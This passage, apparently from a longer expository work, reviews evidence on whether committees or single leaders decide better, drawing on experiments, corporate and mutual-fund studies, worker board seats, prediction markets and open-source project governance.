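| Four members, no leader | 78.4 | 87.1 | 8.7 |
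| Four members, leader | 75.5 | 84.1 | 8.6 |
| Eight members, no leader | 76.8 | 87.1 | 10.3 |
| Eight members, leader | 78.2 | 88.4 | 10.2 |

The gains from deciding as a group were practically identical with and without a leader. After adjusting for the members' ability, Blinder and Morgan estimated that groups with a leader scored 0.16 points lower, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. A large benefit from this kind of leader is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a benefit of one point. Leaders also didn't make groups faster or more likely to move the rate in the right direction.

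Group size made little difference. Groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than groups of four, but only 1.3 more after adjusting for ability, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The larger groups' small advantage seems to have come from patience, since they changed the interest rate slightly less often. Overall, groups averaged 86.6 and individuals 81.1, a wider gap than at Princeton. Practice accounts for much of the gap, as it did at Princeton. Individuals averaged nearly 85 in the last twelve rounds.

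Luck in the first twelve rounds doesn't explain why the leaders added so little. They had scored 10.8 points more than their colleagues, and people who did well in the first solo rounds tended to do well in the last ones. Yet the average ability of a group's members predicted its score better than the leader's ability did.

A more likely reason is that the leaders had little power. Ties were rare, so the casting vote hardly ever mattered, and the other members could outvote the leader. Some of the groups without an official leader may also have had an informal one. Blinder and Morgan add that they chose leaders for skill at the game, not for drawing out quiet colleagues or earning their trust. They also say that ninety minutes among strangers is too short for real leadership to develop. Everyone also had the same goal and faced a routine problem, whereas a central bank's committee may disagree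 about how much inflation to tolerate, or have to act in a financial crisis.

Real leaders can have far more influence. Blinder and Morgan cite an estimate that the views of Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, counted for about as much as those of the rest of its policy committee combined. At the other extreme, the Bank of England's governor Mervyn King sometimes let his committee outvote him. The students' leaders were closer to King. Morgan said in a Newswise press release, *Study suggests role of chief economist may be inflated*, that "a loosely led group may be the right strategy". The paper describes its results more cautiously, as closer to the first word on leadership than the last.

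The experiment compared groups that had a chair with groups that didn't. No group had its best player decide alone while the others watched or advised, but the published averages allow a rough comparison. Leaders scored about 86 on their own before the group rounds, and their groups then scored about the same. Some of the leaders' early success was luck, which would lower their later scores, but further practice would have raised them. These results don't suggest that a group clearly beats a leader chosen on a relevant test.

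### Did committees beat their best member?

An experiment at the London School of Economics, reported in *Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005), tested this more directly. 170 students played a similar game alone for four rounds, then in committees of five for eight rounds, then alone for another four. In the committee rounds, each member entered an interest rate and the computer used the middle one. Everyone could see the others' votes, but not who cast them.

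Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. Individuals improved to 51 in the last four rounds, still far below the committees. A near-optimal rule based on the game's actual equations would have scored 85.

One reason is that the middle vote ignores extreme ones. A few students lost control of the economy when playing alone and scored hundreds of points below zero, which lowered the average. To remove their effect, Lombardelli and colleagues compared each committee with its third-best player. These players averaged about 55 in the last four rounds, and the committees were still 13 points ahead. Lombardelli and colleagues think this is because members learned from one another's votes. But the middle vote doesn't always come from the third-best player. Even good players sometimes pick a bad interest rate, and taking the middle of five votes in every period corrects many of those errors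 too, so part of the 13-point lead may not come from learning.

The committees could talk in only half of their rounds. They scored 67 with discussion and 69 without it, a difference that may well be due to chance. In this game, seeing the others' votes was apparently as useful as hearing their reasons. That may not be true of problems where one person knows something the others can't infer from a vote.

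Whether the committees beat their best member depends on how one picks that member. The person with the highest average over all eight solo rounds scored 65, slightly below the committee's 68. But that average includes the first four rounds, when everyone was still learning. When members are ranked and scored on only the last four solo rounds, the committees beat their second-best member but not their best. This favors the best member, because picking someone by the same rounds used to score them rewards luck. A fairer test would be to choose a leader by their early scores and compare that person's later scores with the committee's.

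### Sharing confidence

Discussion can help when members tell one another how sure they are. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two brief displays of six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person said which display it was in. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

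Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity, s, from how quickly their answers improved as the difference in contrast grew. If a pair settled disagreements by tossing a coin, its sensitivity would be the average of its members'. If it always followed the better member, it would match that person. But if each person reports how confident they are and the more confident one prevails, the pair's sensitivity should be

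(s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally good observers would then be 1.41 times as sensitive together as either is alone. If one is half as sensitive as the other, the pair is still 6 per cent more sensitive than its better member. If one is a fifth as sensitive, the pair is 15 per cent less sensitive than its better member. The pair only matches its better member when the weaker one is √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent, as sensitive as the stronger one, and it does better above that level.

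The results were close to this formula. Pairs whose members had similar ability did better than their better member. Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one person's display to make the pair unequal. The advantage disappeared, and most pairs in which one person was less than 40 per cent as sensitive as the other did worse than the better member alone. When people could share only their answers, not their confidence, pairs matched their better member. When they could talk but never learned which answers were right, pairs still did better than their better member.

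The formula assumes that people report how strong an impression seems by their own standards, without allowing for how reliable they are. Someone with poor eyesight will sometimes feel sure because of a random error, and can then overrule a partner who saw the display properly. The best rule would also account for each person's accuracy, as weighted voting does. The experimenters added the noise secretly, so the weaker partner had no obvious reason to defer. People who know they are worse at a task may defer more.

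*Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (Migdał, Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues, 2011) extended the formulas to larger groups. If n members add up their confidence, the group's sensitivity is √n times the average member's. A majority vote in a large group achieves about 80 per cent of that, so voting loses relatively little sensitivity when members are equally able.

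These formulas also show when a leader should decide alone. In a group of five where four members are equally sensitive, a majority vote beats the fifth member unless they are at least 2.4 times as sensitive as each of the others. If the members share their confidence, that threshold rises to 3.2. A leader who is three times as sensitive as each colleague would therefore do better alone than by majority vote, but better still by taking everyone's confidence into account, provided everyone's errors are independent and they report their confidence honestly.

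Pairs also keep relying on confidence when it points to the wrong answer, and then do worse than individuals, according to later studies by Koriat described in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*. This could happen with the Philadelphia question. Koriat also found that taking the more confident answer, without any conversation, can beat either person alone. *Does interaction matter?* tested this shortcut and found that it worked much worse than discussion when partners differed in ability. Discussion seems to give people some idea of whose confidence to trust.

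### Facts that only one member knows

A group's main advantage over a leader should be that its members know different things. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, found that discussion often wastes this advantage. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. In some groups, every member read all the information, which favoured one candidate. Other groups had the same information between them, but many facts favouring that candidate went to only some members.

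Suppose candidate A has eight strengths and candidate B has four. Every group member learns all four of B's strengths, but each learns only two of A's, and no two members learn the same ones. Each member therefore starts out preferring B. They can discover that A is better only by pooling what they know. If they voted without discussion, they would unanimously choose B, and so would any member deciding alone as leader.

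In Stasser and Titus's study, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information. Only 18 per cent did when the information was divided among the members, even though they were free to tell one another everything.

By chance alone, a group is more likely to discuss facts that everyone knows. If each person in a group of four has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one person comes up 30 per cent of the time, and one known to all four comes up 76 per cent of the time. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so someone who favours one option may see no reason to mention the strengths of another.

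Later experiments have confirmed the problem. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. But these experiments are designed so that the members' first impressions are wrong. When the facts everyone knows point to the right choice, a group can choose well even if its members leave a lot unsaid.

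A leader can have the same problem if her advisers give her only their recommendations. In the example, all four would recommend B. If she privately asks each adviser to list everything they know about both candidates, she can work out that A is better. A group can do the same by having its members write down their facts before anyone states a preference.

### Estimates that converge

Members can also influence one another without exchanging any facts. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, to estimate six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students estimated each quantity five times and earned money for coming close. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and neither for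 the rest.

The method of combining guesses mattered even before the students saw one another's answers. Switzerland recorded 198 murders in 2006. The mean of the students' first guesses was 838, because a few people guessed far too high, but the median was 170. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses to limit the effect of very high ones, and got 174.

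When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of guesses, and students became more confident. An outsider who consulted such a group would find twelve people in close, confident agreement and might not realise that the group was no more accurate than before.

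Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individual students had become more accurate. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed and noted that this follows from the diversity prediction theorem if the guesses became less varied while the group's error stayed the same.

Both sides were right, because they were comparing different things. Letting the students see one another's guesses improves the answer from a student picked at random, but does little or nothing for the average of all twelve. An organisation that plans to combine people's estimates loses nothing by collecting them before a meeting, and can then see how much the members disagreed before they influenced one another.

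Seeing other people's guesses can even make the average more accurate when the first guesses are lopsided. In the Zurich experiment, most students guessed too low, but a few very high guesses pulled up the mean they saw. Moving towards it brought many of them closer to the truth, and Lorenz and colleagues attributed a slight fall in the group's error to this. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of influence depends on both how the first guesses are spread and how concentrated influence is in a few people. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether influence makes crowds better or worse.

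### Proposing ideas and selecting them

All these experiments gave people a question and a set of possible answers. When a group has to come up with its own options, it will probably use only one or two, so the quality of its best idea matters more than the average. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) identifies four factors that affect how good the chosen ideas are: how many ideas the group has, how good they are on average, how much they vary, and how well the group can tell which are best.

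Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. The best of ten ideas will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of thirty about 2.0. Tripling the number of ideas therefore adds only about half a standard deviation, and a group that cancels out its members' differences could easily lose as much. Variety helps even when most of the unusual ideas are bad, because the group can discard them. But if the group picks at random because it can't tell good ideas from bad ones, it will get an average idea no matter how many it has.

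Girotra and colleagues asked students in groups of four to think of new products, sometimes working together for the whole session and sometimes working alone first and then meeting. Groups had more and better ideas when their members started alone, and were also better at judging which ideas were good. Ideas that built on other people's suggestions were no better than the rest, though brainstorming guides often recommend this approach.

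Proposing ideas together probably worked less well because only one person can speak at a time and the first suggestions steer everyone else's thinking. The experiment supports having several people work separately and meet afterwards. It doesn't show that one person should do the proposing, since the better method still pooled the ideas of four people.

*The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection in the Innovation Process* (Keum and See, 2017) combined a field study with a laboratory experiment. It found that more managerial authority led to worse results when people were generating ideas, but could lead to better results when they were choosing which to pursue. People may hold back unusual suggestions if a boss is watching, while a group of equals may find it hard to reject a colleague's favourite. A company could therefore collect ideas widely and let a manager choose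 among them, although a manager who chooses badly will undo the benefit.

### Teams of forecasters

Laboratory groups usually meet once, for an hour or two, but thousands of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project worked on hard questions for months. They estimated the probability of events such as elections, wars and changes of government. The project was one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm began in 2011.

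*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a project that randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams. Team members could share information and criticise one another's reasoning, but each gave their own forecast. The project scored forecasts by squared error, so a forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happened scored much better than one of 40 per cent.

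People in teams were more accurate than people working alone, by 23 per cent after the first year according to *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015). Participants were assigned at random, so the teams can't have won by attracting better forecasters. However, the project picked its "superforecasters" from the top 2 per cent of the first year's participants and put them in elite teams, so their success combines ability with teamwork.

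The Zurich students saw only one another's numerical guesses, and the group gained little. The forecasters gained much more because their teams also exchanged facts and arguments. It also helped that they could look things up, change their minds as news came in, and see regular scores.

The 23 per cent compares forecasters in teams with forecasters working alone. An organisation that could just average independent forecasts needs a comparison of pooled results to learn whether discussion is worthwhile. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared pooled forecasts with prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events, over two seasons with more than 2,400 participants. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of forecasts. But team forecasts beat the markets when they were combined using a formula that gave more weight to recent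 forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for a general tendency to be too cautious. Teamwork and a good aggregation rule both mattered. Neither study tested a team against a leader with the final say.

### Chess against a crowd

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game on the internet against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part over four months. They had a day to vote on each move and played the one with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but it was close for a long time, and he said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

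The World did more than average the opinions of amateurs. Four young players recommended moves, and one of them, Irina Krush, became the main organiser of its analysis. Volunteers examined variations on a public forum, and she combined their work with her own. A voter who knew little about chess could follow her advice. The slow pace allowed a discussion that nobody could have organised in an ordinary game. It also gave Kasparov more time, and he could read his opponents' forum. Voters could also use chess programs, which were already strong.

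The arrangement depended heavily on its coordinator. Late in the game, a delay kept Krush's recommendation from reaching the voters in time, and they chose a different move. Plurality voting also made it hard to follow a plan, because different people might vote on each move.

In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, faced about 143,000 people in a game of freestyle chess on Chess.com. Freestyle chess shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are of little use. The World again had a day for each move, and after about six weeks it forced a draw by repeating checks. Chess programs were by then much stronger than any human, and because people were voting from home, nobody could be sure how many had consulted one. A few strong players or computer users could have influenced the result by persuading others on the forum.

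Two games are weak evidence of how strong a crowd is. Under chess's rating system, a side rated 200 points below its opponent should score about 24 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. That could mean 10 wins, 28 draws and 62 losses in a hundred games. An equally strong side might win 25, draw 50 and lose 25. On these figures, a crowd as strong as Carlsen would be less than twice as likely to draw a single game against him as a crowd rated 200 points lower. The conditions in 1999 and 2025 were also too different to treat the games as two trials of the same thing.

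Judging by the games, the crowd very likely played better than its average member, who would have lost quickly to either champion. But most voters could have done that by copying one good adviser. A test of what the vote added would have Krush play a series of games with the same time, forum and computers, but make the final choice of every move herself.

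## Do firms do better when power is shared or concentrated?

Companies allow many more comparisons than champion chess does. In some, the chief executive makes every major decision, while in others the top managers have to agree. The economists Adams, Almeida and Ferreira compared the two kinds in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005). They predicted that companies with powerful chief executives would have more of the best results and more of the worst, but not that either kind would do better on average.

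The prediction follows from Sah and Stiglitz's work on fallible evaluators. A colleague who can say no will stop some terrible plans and also some brilliant ones. *Fallible Executives, Centralization of Decision-Making and Corporate Performance* (2001), an earlier draft by Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, gives the example of AT&T. Between 1997 and 1999 its chief executive, C. Michael Armstrong, bought a series of companies so that AT&T could sell every kind of telecommunications service. Its president, John Zeglis, disagreed with the strategy, which was clearly failing by the summer of 2000. If the two had needed to agree, AT&T might have avoided the mistake, but it would also have missed out on the plan if Armstrong had been right.

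Compromise also makes extreme decisions rarer. If three equally able executives settle on the average of their views, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the final decision's error will typically be 73 per cent as large as one person's. This improves average performance if unusually bad decisions lose the firm more than unusually good ones gain it.

Power is hard to observe, so Adams and colleagues looked for three signs that a chief executive had it: being a founder of the company, being the only manager on the board, and holding the top titles alone, with no separate chairman or president. They studied 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, using data from 1992 to 1999.

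For each month, the researchers estimated what a company's stock return should have been, given the market's return, and measured how far the actual return was above or below that. The average gap was 6.5 percentage points. It was 18.5 per cent larger when a founder was in charge, after allowing for the company's size, age, debt, industry and other factors. It was 4.6 per cent larger when the chief executive was the only manager on the board, and whether the chief executive held several titles made no clear difference. Over the eight years, the standard deviation of a founder-led company's returns was about 22 per cent higher than average.

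These effects appeared almost entirely in industries that give managers a lot of discretion, such as industrial machinery. In industries that give them little, such as petroleum products, power made virtually no difference. In a book excerpt on whether chief executives matter, Diamond (2026) similarly advises ambitious readers to run a perfume company rather than a public utility.

The results for average performance were mixed. Founders' companies earned about 1.7 percentage points more on their assets than other companies, while companies whose chief executive was the only manager on the board earned about 1.2 points less. Both kinds had higher stock market values relative to their assets. Adams and colleagues found no evidence that companies with powerful chief executives do worse on average.

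That conclusion may overrate powerful chief executives, because the sample excludes companies that collapsed before 1998. Suppose companies with weak and powerful chief executives both earn 10 per cent on average, with standard deviations of 10 and 20 points. If every company that earns less than −5 per cent disappears, the survivors will average 11.4 per cent under weak chief executives and 17.8 per cent under powerful ones. Powerful chief executives would then look better only because their companies' results vary more.

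### Does power change results, or do results bring power?

A board may reward a successful chief executive with the chairmanship, and a company in trouble may put one person in charge to act faster. Powerful chief executives would then be common at companies with extreme results even if that power did not affect the results.

Adams and colleagues tested this by checking whether the change in the chief executive's power or the extreme returns came first. After a chief executive became the only manager on the board, very high or very low returns became more likely. Extreme returns didn't make that change in the board more likely, and may have made it slightly less likely. The test provides little evidence about founders, because companies rarely gained or lost a founder as chief executive during the period.

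A dead founder can't run a company, and a company with several founders is more likely to still have one in charge. They used only these two facts to predict which companies had founders as chief executives, and the predicted companies' returns varied more. The estimated effect was about four times as large as in the simple comparison, enough to nearly double the typical variability of returns. That seems too much for one person to cause. Companies with living founders may differ from others in ways that the controls for age and industry miss, such as relying on newer technology.

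Sudden deaths of chief executives come closer to an experiment, because boards don't choose when they happen. The working paper *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023, revised May 2026) covers 449 chief executives of American public companies who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. After a sudden death, the company's stock price changed little on average, but it fell by at least 13 per cent in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11 per cent in another tenth.

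The contrast was sharpest for founders. Share prices fell by an average of 5.9 per cent when a founder under 59 died and rose by 7.0 per cent when the founder was over 65. These price reactions also helped predict which companies would fail. Within three years, the third of companies with the worst reactions had a failure rate 8.5 percentage points higher than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions had a rate 5.7 points lower.

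The person in charge affects results, sometimes for the worse. The price rises after older founders' deaths suggest that some leaders gain power through early success and keep it after they are no longer right for the job. But these deaths only let us compare one leader with the next, so they can't show whether a committee would have done better than either.

### Leadership in a crisis, and in ordinary years

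Concentrated power may be most useful when there is no time to consult. *Powerful CEOs in uncertain times* (Zheng, 2022) studied 2,732 American public companies and mainly counted chief executives as powerful if they also chaired the board. Between 20 February and 20 March 2020, when the pandemic crashed the stock market, companies with powerful chief executives had 2.8 per cent higher returns than the rest. The same weeks of 2019 showed no such difference. The crash came too quickly for boards to change leaders in response, so reverse causation is less of a worry.

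Zheng also found that boards became less likely to dismiss powerful chief executives as uncertainty grew, mainly at companies whose directors sat on many other boards. Busy directors are slow to approve decisions, so this fits the idea that a powerful chief executive saves time. In Csaszar and Eggers's model, pooling opinions is the better choice when a market changes radically, because nobody's expertise fits it any more. Both could be right if pooling gives better answers but takes too long. Still, the 2020 crash was a single event, and a month of stock prices reflects what investors expected, which may differ from how the decisions turned out.

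Some researchers doubt that chief executives matter much under any conditions. According to a 2021 report in the governance magazine Board Agenda, Arturo Bris and Maryam Zargari studied 3,692 chief executives at 2,103 companies around the world. They attributed only about 2 per cent of the variability in stock returns to chief executives, compared with 11 per cent to global changes and 4 per cent to national ones.

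Two per cent may be more than it sounds. If it refers to variance, as such figures usually do, the standard deviation due to chief executives is 14 per cent of the total standard deviation. For a company whose annual returns have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, a chief executive one standard deviation better than average would add nearly 6 points a year.

However, luck can make equally able chief executives appear to differ in skill. With the same 40-point standard deviation, the average returns of equally able chief executives who each served five years would have a standard deviation of about 18 points. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter*, argues that most of the measured effect of chief executives is chance, although other researchers dispute the methods.

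A small average effect is compatible with what Adams and colleagues found. Studies like Bris and Zargari's look for chief executives whose companies do persistently better or worse than others. A chief executive who makes one superb acquisition and one disastrous one may make returns much more variable without changing their average. There may also be no single best amount of power for a leader to keep. According to the NBER research summary *CEOs and Firm Performance*, chief executives differ in how much they delegate, and what matters is how well their approach fits the company's needs.

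### Mutual funds with one manager or several

Mutual funds provide a more direct test of approval rules. Most organisations keep no record of the projects they turned down, but researchers can see which stocks a fund bought, which it passed over and how both performed. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's model, using more than 150,000 purchases by 609 American funds.

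Csaszar used descriptions by the research firm Morningstar to sort the funds into three groups. In some, one manager made all the decisions. In others, several managers each ran part of the fund and could buy stocks without the others' approval. In the rest, all the managers had to agree.

To measure errors, he compared each fund's purchases with 100,000 random portfolios of the same size, drawn from stocks the fund had recently held. The error scores below are in standard deviations, and random picks have an expected score of zero. Higher scores mean costlier errors.

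| Who can approve a purchase | Number of funds | Stocks bought per quarter | Good stocks missed (score) | Bad stocks bought (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Any one of several managers | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| All the managers together | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

As the model predicts, funds that required agreement bought fewer bad stocks but missed more good ones than funds whose managers acted independently. Funds with a single manager were in between, although their differences from the unanimous funds could be due to chance. The two scores add up to about zero in every group, so no structure picked stocks better overall than random selection.

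Missing a stock that would have gained a dollar costs a fund as much as buying one that loses a dollar, so swapping one error for the other brings no benefit. Structure also had little effect, explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in either error. When Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar had to assume they decided unanimously.

Most earlier studies found that funds run by teams had returns no better than, or slightly worse than, those run by single managers. Patel and Sarkissian (2017), in *To Group or Not to Group*, blamed bad data. They checked 100 funds against official filings. Two databases popular with researchers correctly recorded whether a fund had one manager or several in only 77 and 83 per cent of cases, compared with 96 per cent for a newer database.

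In the better data for 1992 to 2010, teams earned 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more a year than single managers, before fees and after adjusting for risk. On a fund of $1 billion, that is $3 million to $4 million a year, which could pay for several extra managers. Teams of three had the clearest advantage, at 0.58 points. Teams of five or more did about as well, but there were too few of them to be sure.

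Random labelling errors can't fully explain the earlier results. If half of all funds have teams and a database mislabels 23 per cent of each kind, a true advantage of 0.4 points would shrink to about 0.2 but not vanish or become negative, so the mistakes must have been more common among certain kinds of funds. Patel and Sarkissian's comparison of the databases supports this, since the older data understated the benefit of teams by 0.4 to 0.5 points.

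Researchers agree more widely that teams are steadier. In *Is a Team Different from the Sum of its Parts*, Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi (2010) found that teams chose less extreme investment styles and were less likely to have extreme results, much as Adams and colleagues found for companies without a dominant chief executive. In *Risk management and team-managed mutual funds* (Bär, Ciccotello and Ruenzi, 2010), teams were also more stable, but their returns after fees were slightly lower than single managers'. Investors still put significantly more new money into team-managed funds, so a fund company may prefer a team even if it doesn't pick better stocks.

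Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* describes research by Patel, Sarkissian and Yu Xia, who found that teams of equals tended to earn more than teams with a leader and were better at choosing securities. But fund companies decide which funds get a leader, and they may appoint one where the other managers are inexperienced, which could also explain the difference. Blinder and Morgan ran an experiment that assigned leaders to some groups and not to others, and found that having a leader made almost no difference.

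### Employees on the board

Unlike fund managers, employees and shareholders may not share a goal. Germany requires many companies to give employees seats on the supervisory board, which appoints executives, can dismiss them, and approves major investments. In 1979 the economists Jensen and Meckling predicted that workers with this power would consume the company's assets and that investors would stop providing capital.

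Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) used a change in German law to test this in *Labor in the Boardroom*. Until August 1994, every German stock corporation, apart from some family-owned ones, had to give a third of its board seats to employees. The reform abolished the rule for smaller corporations founded after that date, but older ones still had to follow it. Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded in the two years before the reform with those founded in the two years after. Founders didn't seem to have timed their incorporation to avoid the rule, so the two groups should have been similar in other ways.

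Giving employees seats on the board had no detectable effect on wages, and the results rule out an increase of more than about 4 per cent. Companies with employees on the board had, if anything, more capital, and each worker produced 2 to 8 per cent more value. The seats had no clear effect on profits. These results contradict Jensen and Meckling's prediction, at least for boards where employees are a minority.

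Evidence from other countries is similar. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, summarise evidence that a Finnish reform raised wages slightly and productivity by more, and that a 2015 French reform had similar results, even though labour relations are much more hostile in France. Across ten major reforms in European democracies, they found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or GDP per person, but the margins of error were wide.

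The effects are small partly because employees can rarely outvote shareholders. On a board with six shareholder representatives and three employees, the employees need two of the six to vote with them. In the largest German companies employees have half the seats, but shareholders can break a tie. Jäger and Schoefer add that many European companies already consult their workers informally, and that unions and labour law may already deal with many of the problems that board seats are meant to solve.

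Some simple comparisons show larger effects. In *Economic Democracy at Work*, Scarpino used data for 2023 and 2024 and found that workers at German companies received a larger share of the value their company produced when they had seats on the board. But the number of seats now depends largely on a company's size, so this difference may have other causes.

### When the workers own the company

In a worker cooperative, the employees own the company and usually elect its board. Studies of French firms have found cooperatives about as productive as conventional companies, and a study in Uruguay found them less likely to close. When prices fell, plywood cooperatives in the north-western United States tended to cut their members' pay, while conventional mills cut jobs. It is hard to tell how much of any benefit comes from voting, because members also share the profits and people probably start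 and join cooperatives where they expect them to work.

Cooperatives are rare despite these results. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann offered an explanation in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). Shareholders disagree about many things, but nearly all of them want a higher return. Workers may want different things depending on their age, job and workplace, and settling those conflicts takes time and can produce bad decisions.

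Suppose three departments vote on how to divide a $90,000 bonus. They start with $30,000 each, but two of them can outvote the third and take $45,000 each. The department left with nothing can then offer one of those two $50,000 and keep $40,000 for itself. The department now left out can offer the one getting $40,000 an even split of $45,000 each. Every division loses to another, just as every option did in the cycle among Ann, Ben and Cara.

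Hansmann argued that this is why worker ownership is most common among people who do similar work, such as the partners in a law firm. Many of the plywood cooperatives avoided the problem by paying every member the same wage. Members of a cooperative can also elect a board that hires managers, and leave most other decisions to the board and those managers. This makes disagreement less damaging, but it also brings back a leader with wide powers.

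### Hierarchy in start-ups

In *The Myth of the Flat Start-up* (2022), the management scholar Saerom Lee studied a large sample of video game studios and found that those with more levels of management had less creative success but more commercial success. The results partly support the many founders who avoid hierarchy because they think it stifles new ideas.

Lee argues that people in flat companies propose ideas freely, but a few managers have too many people to direct, so employees drift into power struggles or keep exploring ideas when they should be finishing a game. Keum and See's experiment found a similar split between generating ideas and selecting them.

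The companies in these comparisons chose their own structures. A studio that expects a hit may hire managers to prepare for it, which would make hierarchy look more profitable than it is. But expected sales wouldn't so easily explain why studios with more managers had less creative success. If Lee is right, a start-up might benefit from staying flat while it looks for an idea and adding managers once it has to deliver it.

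### Betting on the company's future

A company can improve the information that reaches its leaders without changing who is in charge. Some have set up internal prediction markets, where a contract might pay one dollar if a product launches on time. If the contract trades at 70 cents, the price implies about a 70 per cent chance, and an employee who thinks the chance is 85 per cent can expect to profit by buying. Purchases raise the price, so people with good information can influence the forecast without persuading their boss.

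The main evidence is *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), in which the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz analysed markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials. At all three, the markets were more accurate than the company's own experts, with up to 25 per cent less mean squared error, which makes the typical error up to about 13 per cent smaller. This is useful to a company that plans production around sales forecasts, but managers may hardly notice it in everyday decisions.

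The clearest bias was at Google, where employees overestimated the chance of outcomes good for the company. An earlier study of the same market found more optimism among new employees and on days when Google's stock rose. It also found that people who sat near one another made similar trades, so the market had fewer independent opinions than traders. The biases generally shrank over time, as experienced traders profited from correcting them.

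Cowgill had helped create Google's market when he worked there, so he wasn't a complete outsider. But the study used trading records, and compared prices and experts' forecasts with what happened. That makes it much stronger evidence than a company's own account of how well its system works.

Although accurate, these markets haven't become common or permanent. Google let its first one lapse and started another in 2020. One likely obstacle is that a low price on a project finishing on time can embarrass the manager who promised it would. Markets also need enough traders, and companies usually offer only small prizes because real-money betting raises legal problems. A leader who learns from a forecast that a project will be late still has to work out what to do about it, and so may see little benefit in paying for the forecast.

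### Bridgewater's weighted votes

The investment firm Bridgewater tried to apply a similar idea in everyday meetings. Its founder, Ray Dalio, describes the system in *Principles* (2017). Employees used an app to rate one another on dozens of qualities, and the firm combined these ratings with other information on their records to estimate how "believable" each person was on a given subject. When people disagreed, the app could show both an equal vote and one weighted by believability.

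Shapley and Grofman's work supports giving more weight to the votes of people who are more often right, but setting those weights requires long track records. Few people have made enough comparable decisions about whom to hire or which strategy to follow. Firms can use colleagues' ratings instead, but colleagues may favor people who are confident or popular, or who agree with the founder.

Nobody has published independent data comparing Bridgewater's weighted votes with equal votes or with its leaders' own choices. The firm's success doesn't show which method works best, because it also relied on computer models and on Dalio's own judgment. Dalio treated the weighted vote as a tool for the person responsible for a decision, who could overrule it. In *The Fund* (2023), which Bridgewater disputes, the journalist Rob Copeland reports that a small circle around Dalio made the important investment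 decisions.

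## How do open-source projects decide, and what follows when a founder hands over?

An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program's code, so people who disagree with a project's leaders can develop their own copy, called a fork. Bridgewater's employees could resign if they disliked how the firm weighed their opinions, but they couldn't take a copy of the firm with them. Many open-source contributors are also volunteers, so project leaders can't order them to do anything.

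A project usually begins with one person, who has the final say because they control the repository that holds the official code. As the project grows, its members may keep this arrangement or choose another way to settle disagreements.

### Settling a disputed change

Some projects have a benevolent dictator, a leader (usually the founder) who has the last word, though contributors are free to leave. The arrangement is often informal, but Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Governance in Practice*, quote a project that put it in writing. The rules of zellij, a tool for working in several command-line windows at once, let one person make the final decision on finances and collaborations and veto what the group decides. He is supposed to hear objections first and use the veto only as a last resort. Karl Fogel, a developer whose handbook *Producing Open Source Software* first appeared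 in 2005, writes that good dictators generally work this way, letting contributors argue until they agree and deciding only when an argument goes nowhere.

Other projects approve a change unless someone objects. At the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of projects, a developer can announce a plan and go ahead if nobody objects within a set period, usually 72 hours. An established contributor can veto a change to the code by giving a technical reason, which blocks the change until they withdraw the veto. Silence counts as approval, even from people who haven't read the proposal. Suppose anyone who reads a bad change has a 30 per cent chance of spotting the problem. If ten people read it, at least one will object 97 per cent of the time. If only three read it and the other seven say nothing, the chance of an objection falls to 66 per cent.

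A third arrangement is a steering council, a small elected body that holds final authority. Its members vote on disputed changes, and contributors who dislike the results can vote for other candidates at the next election.

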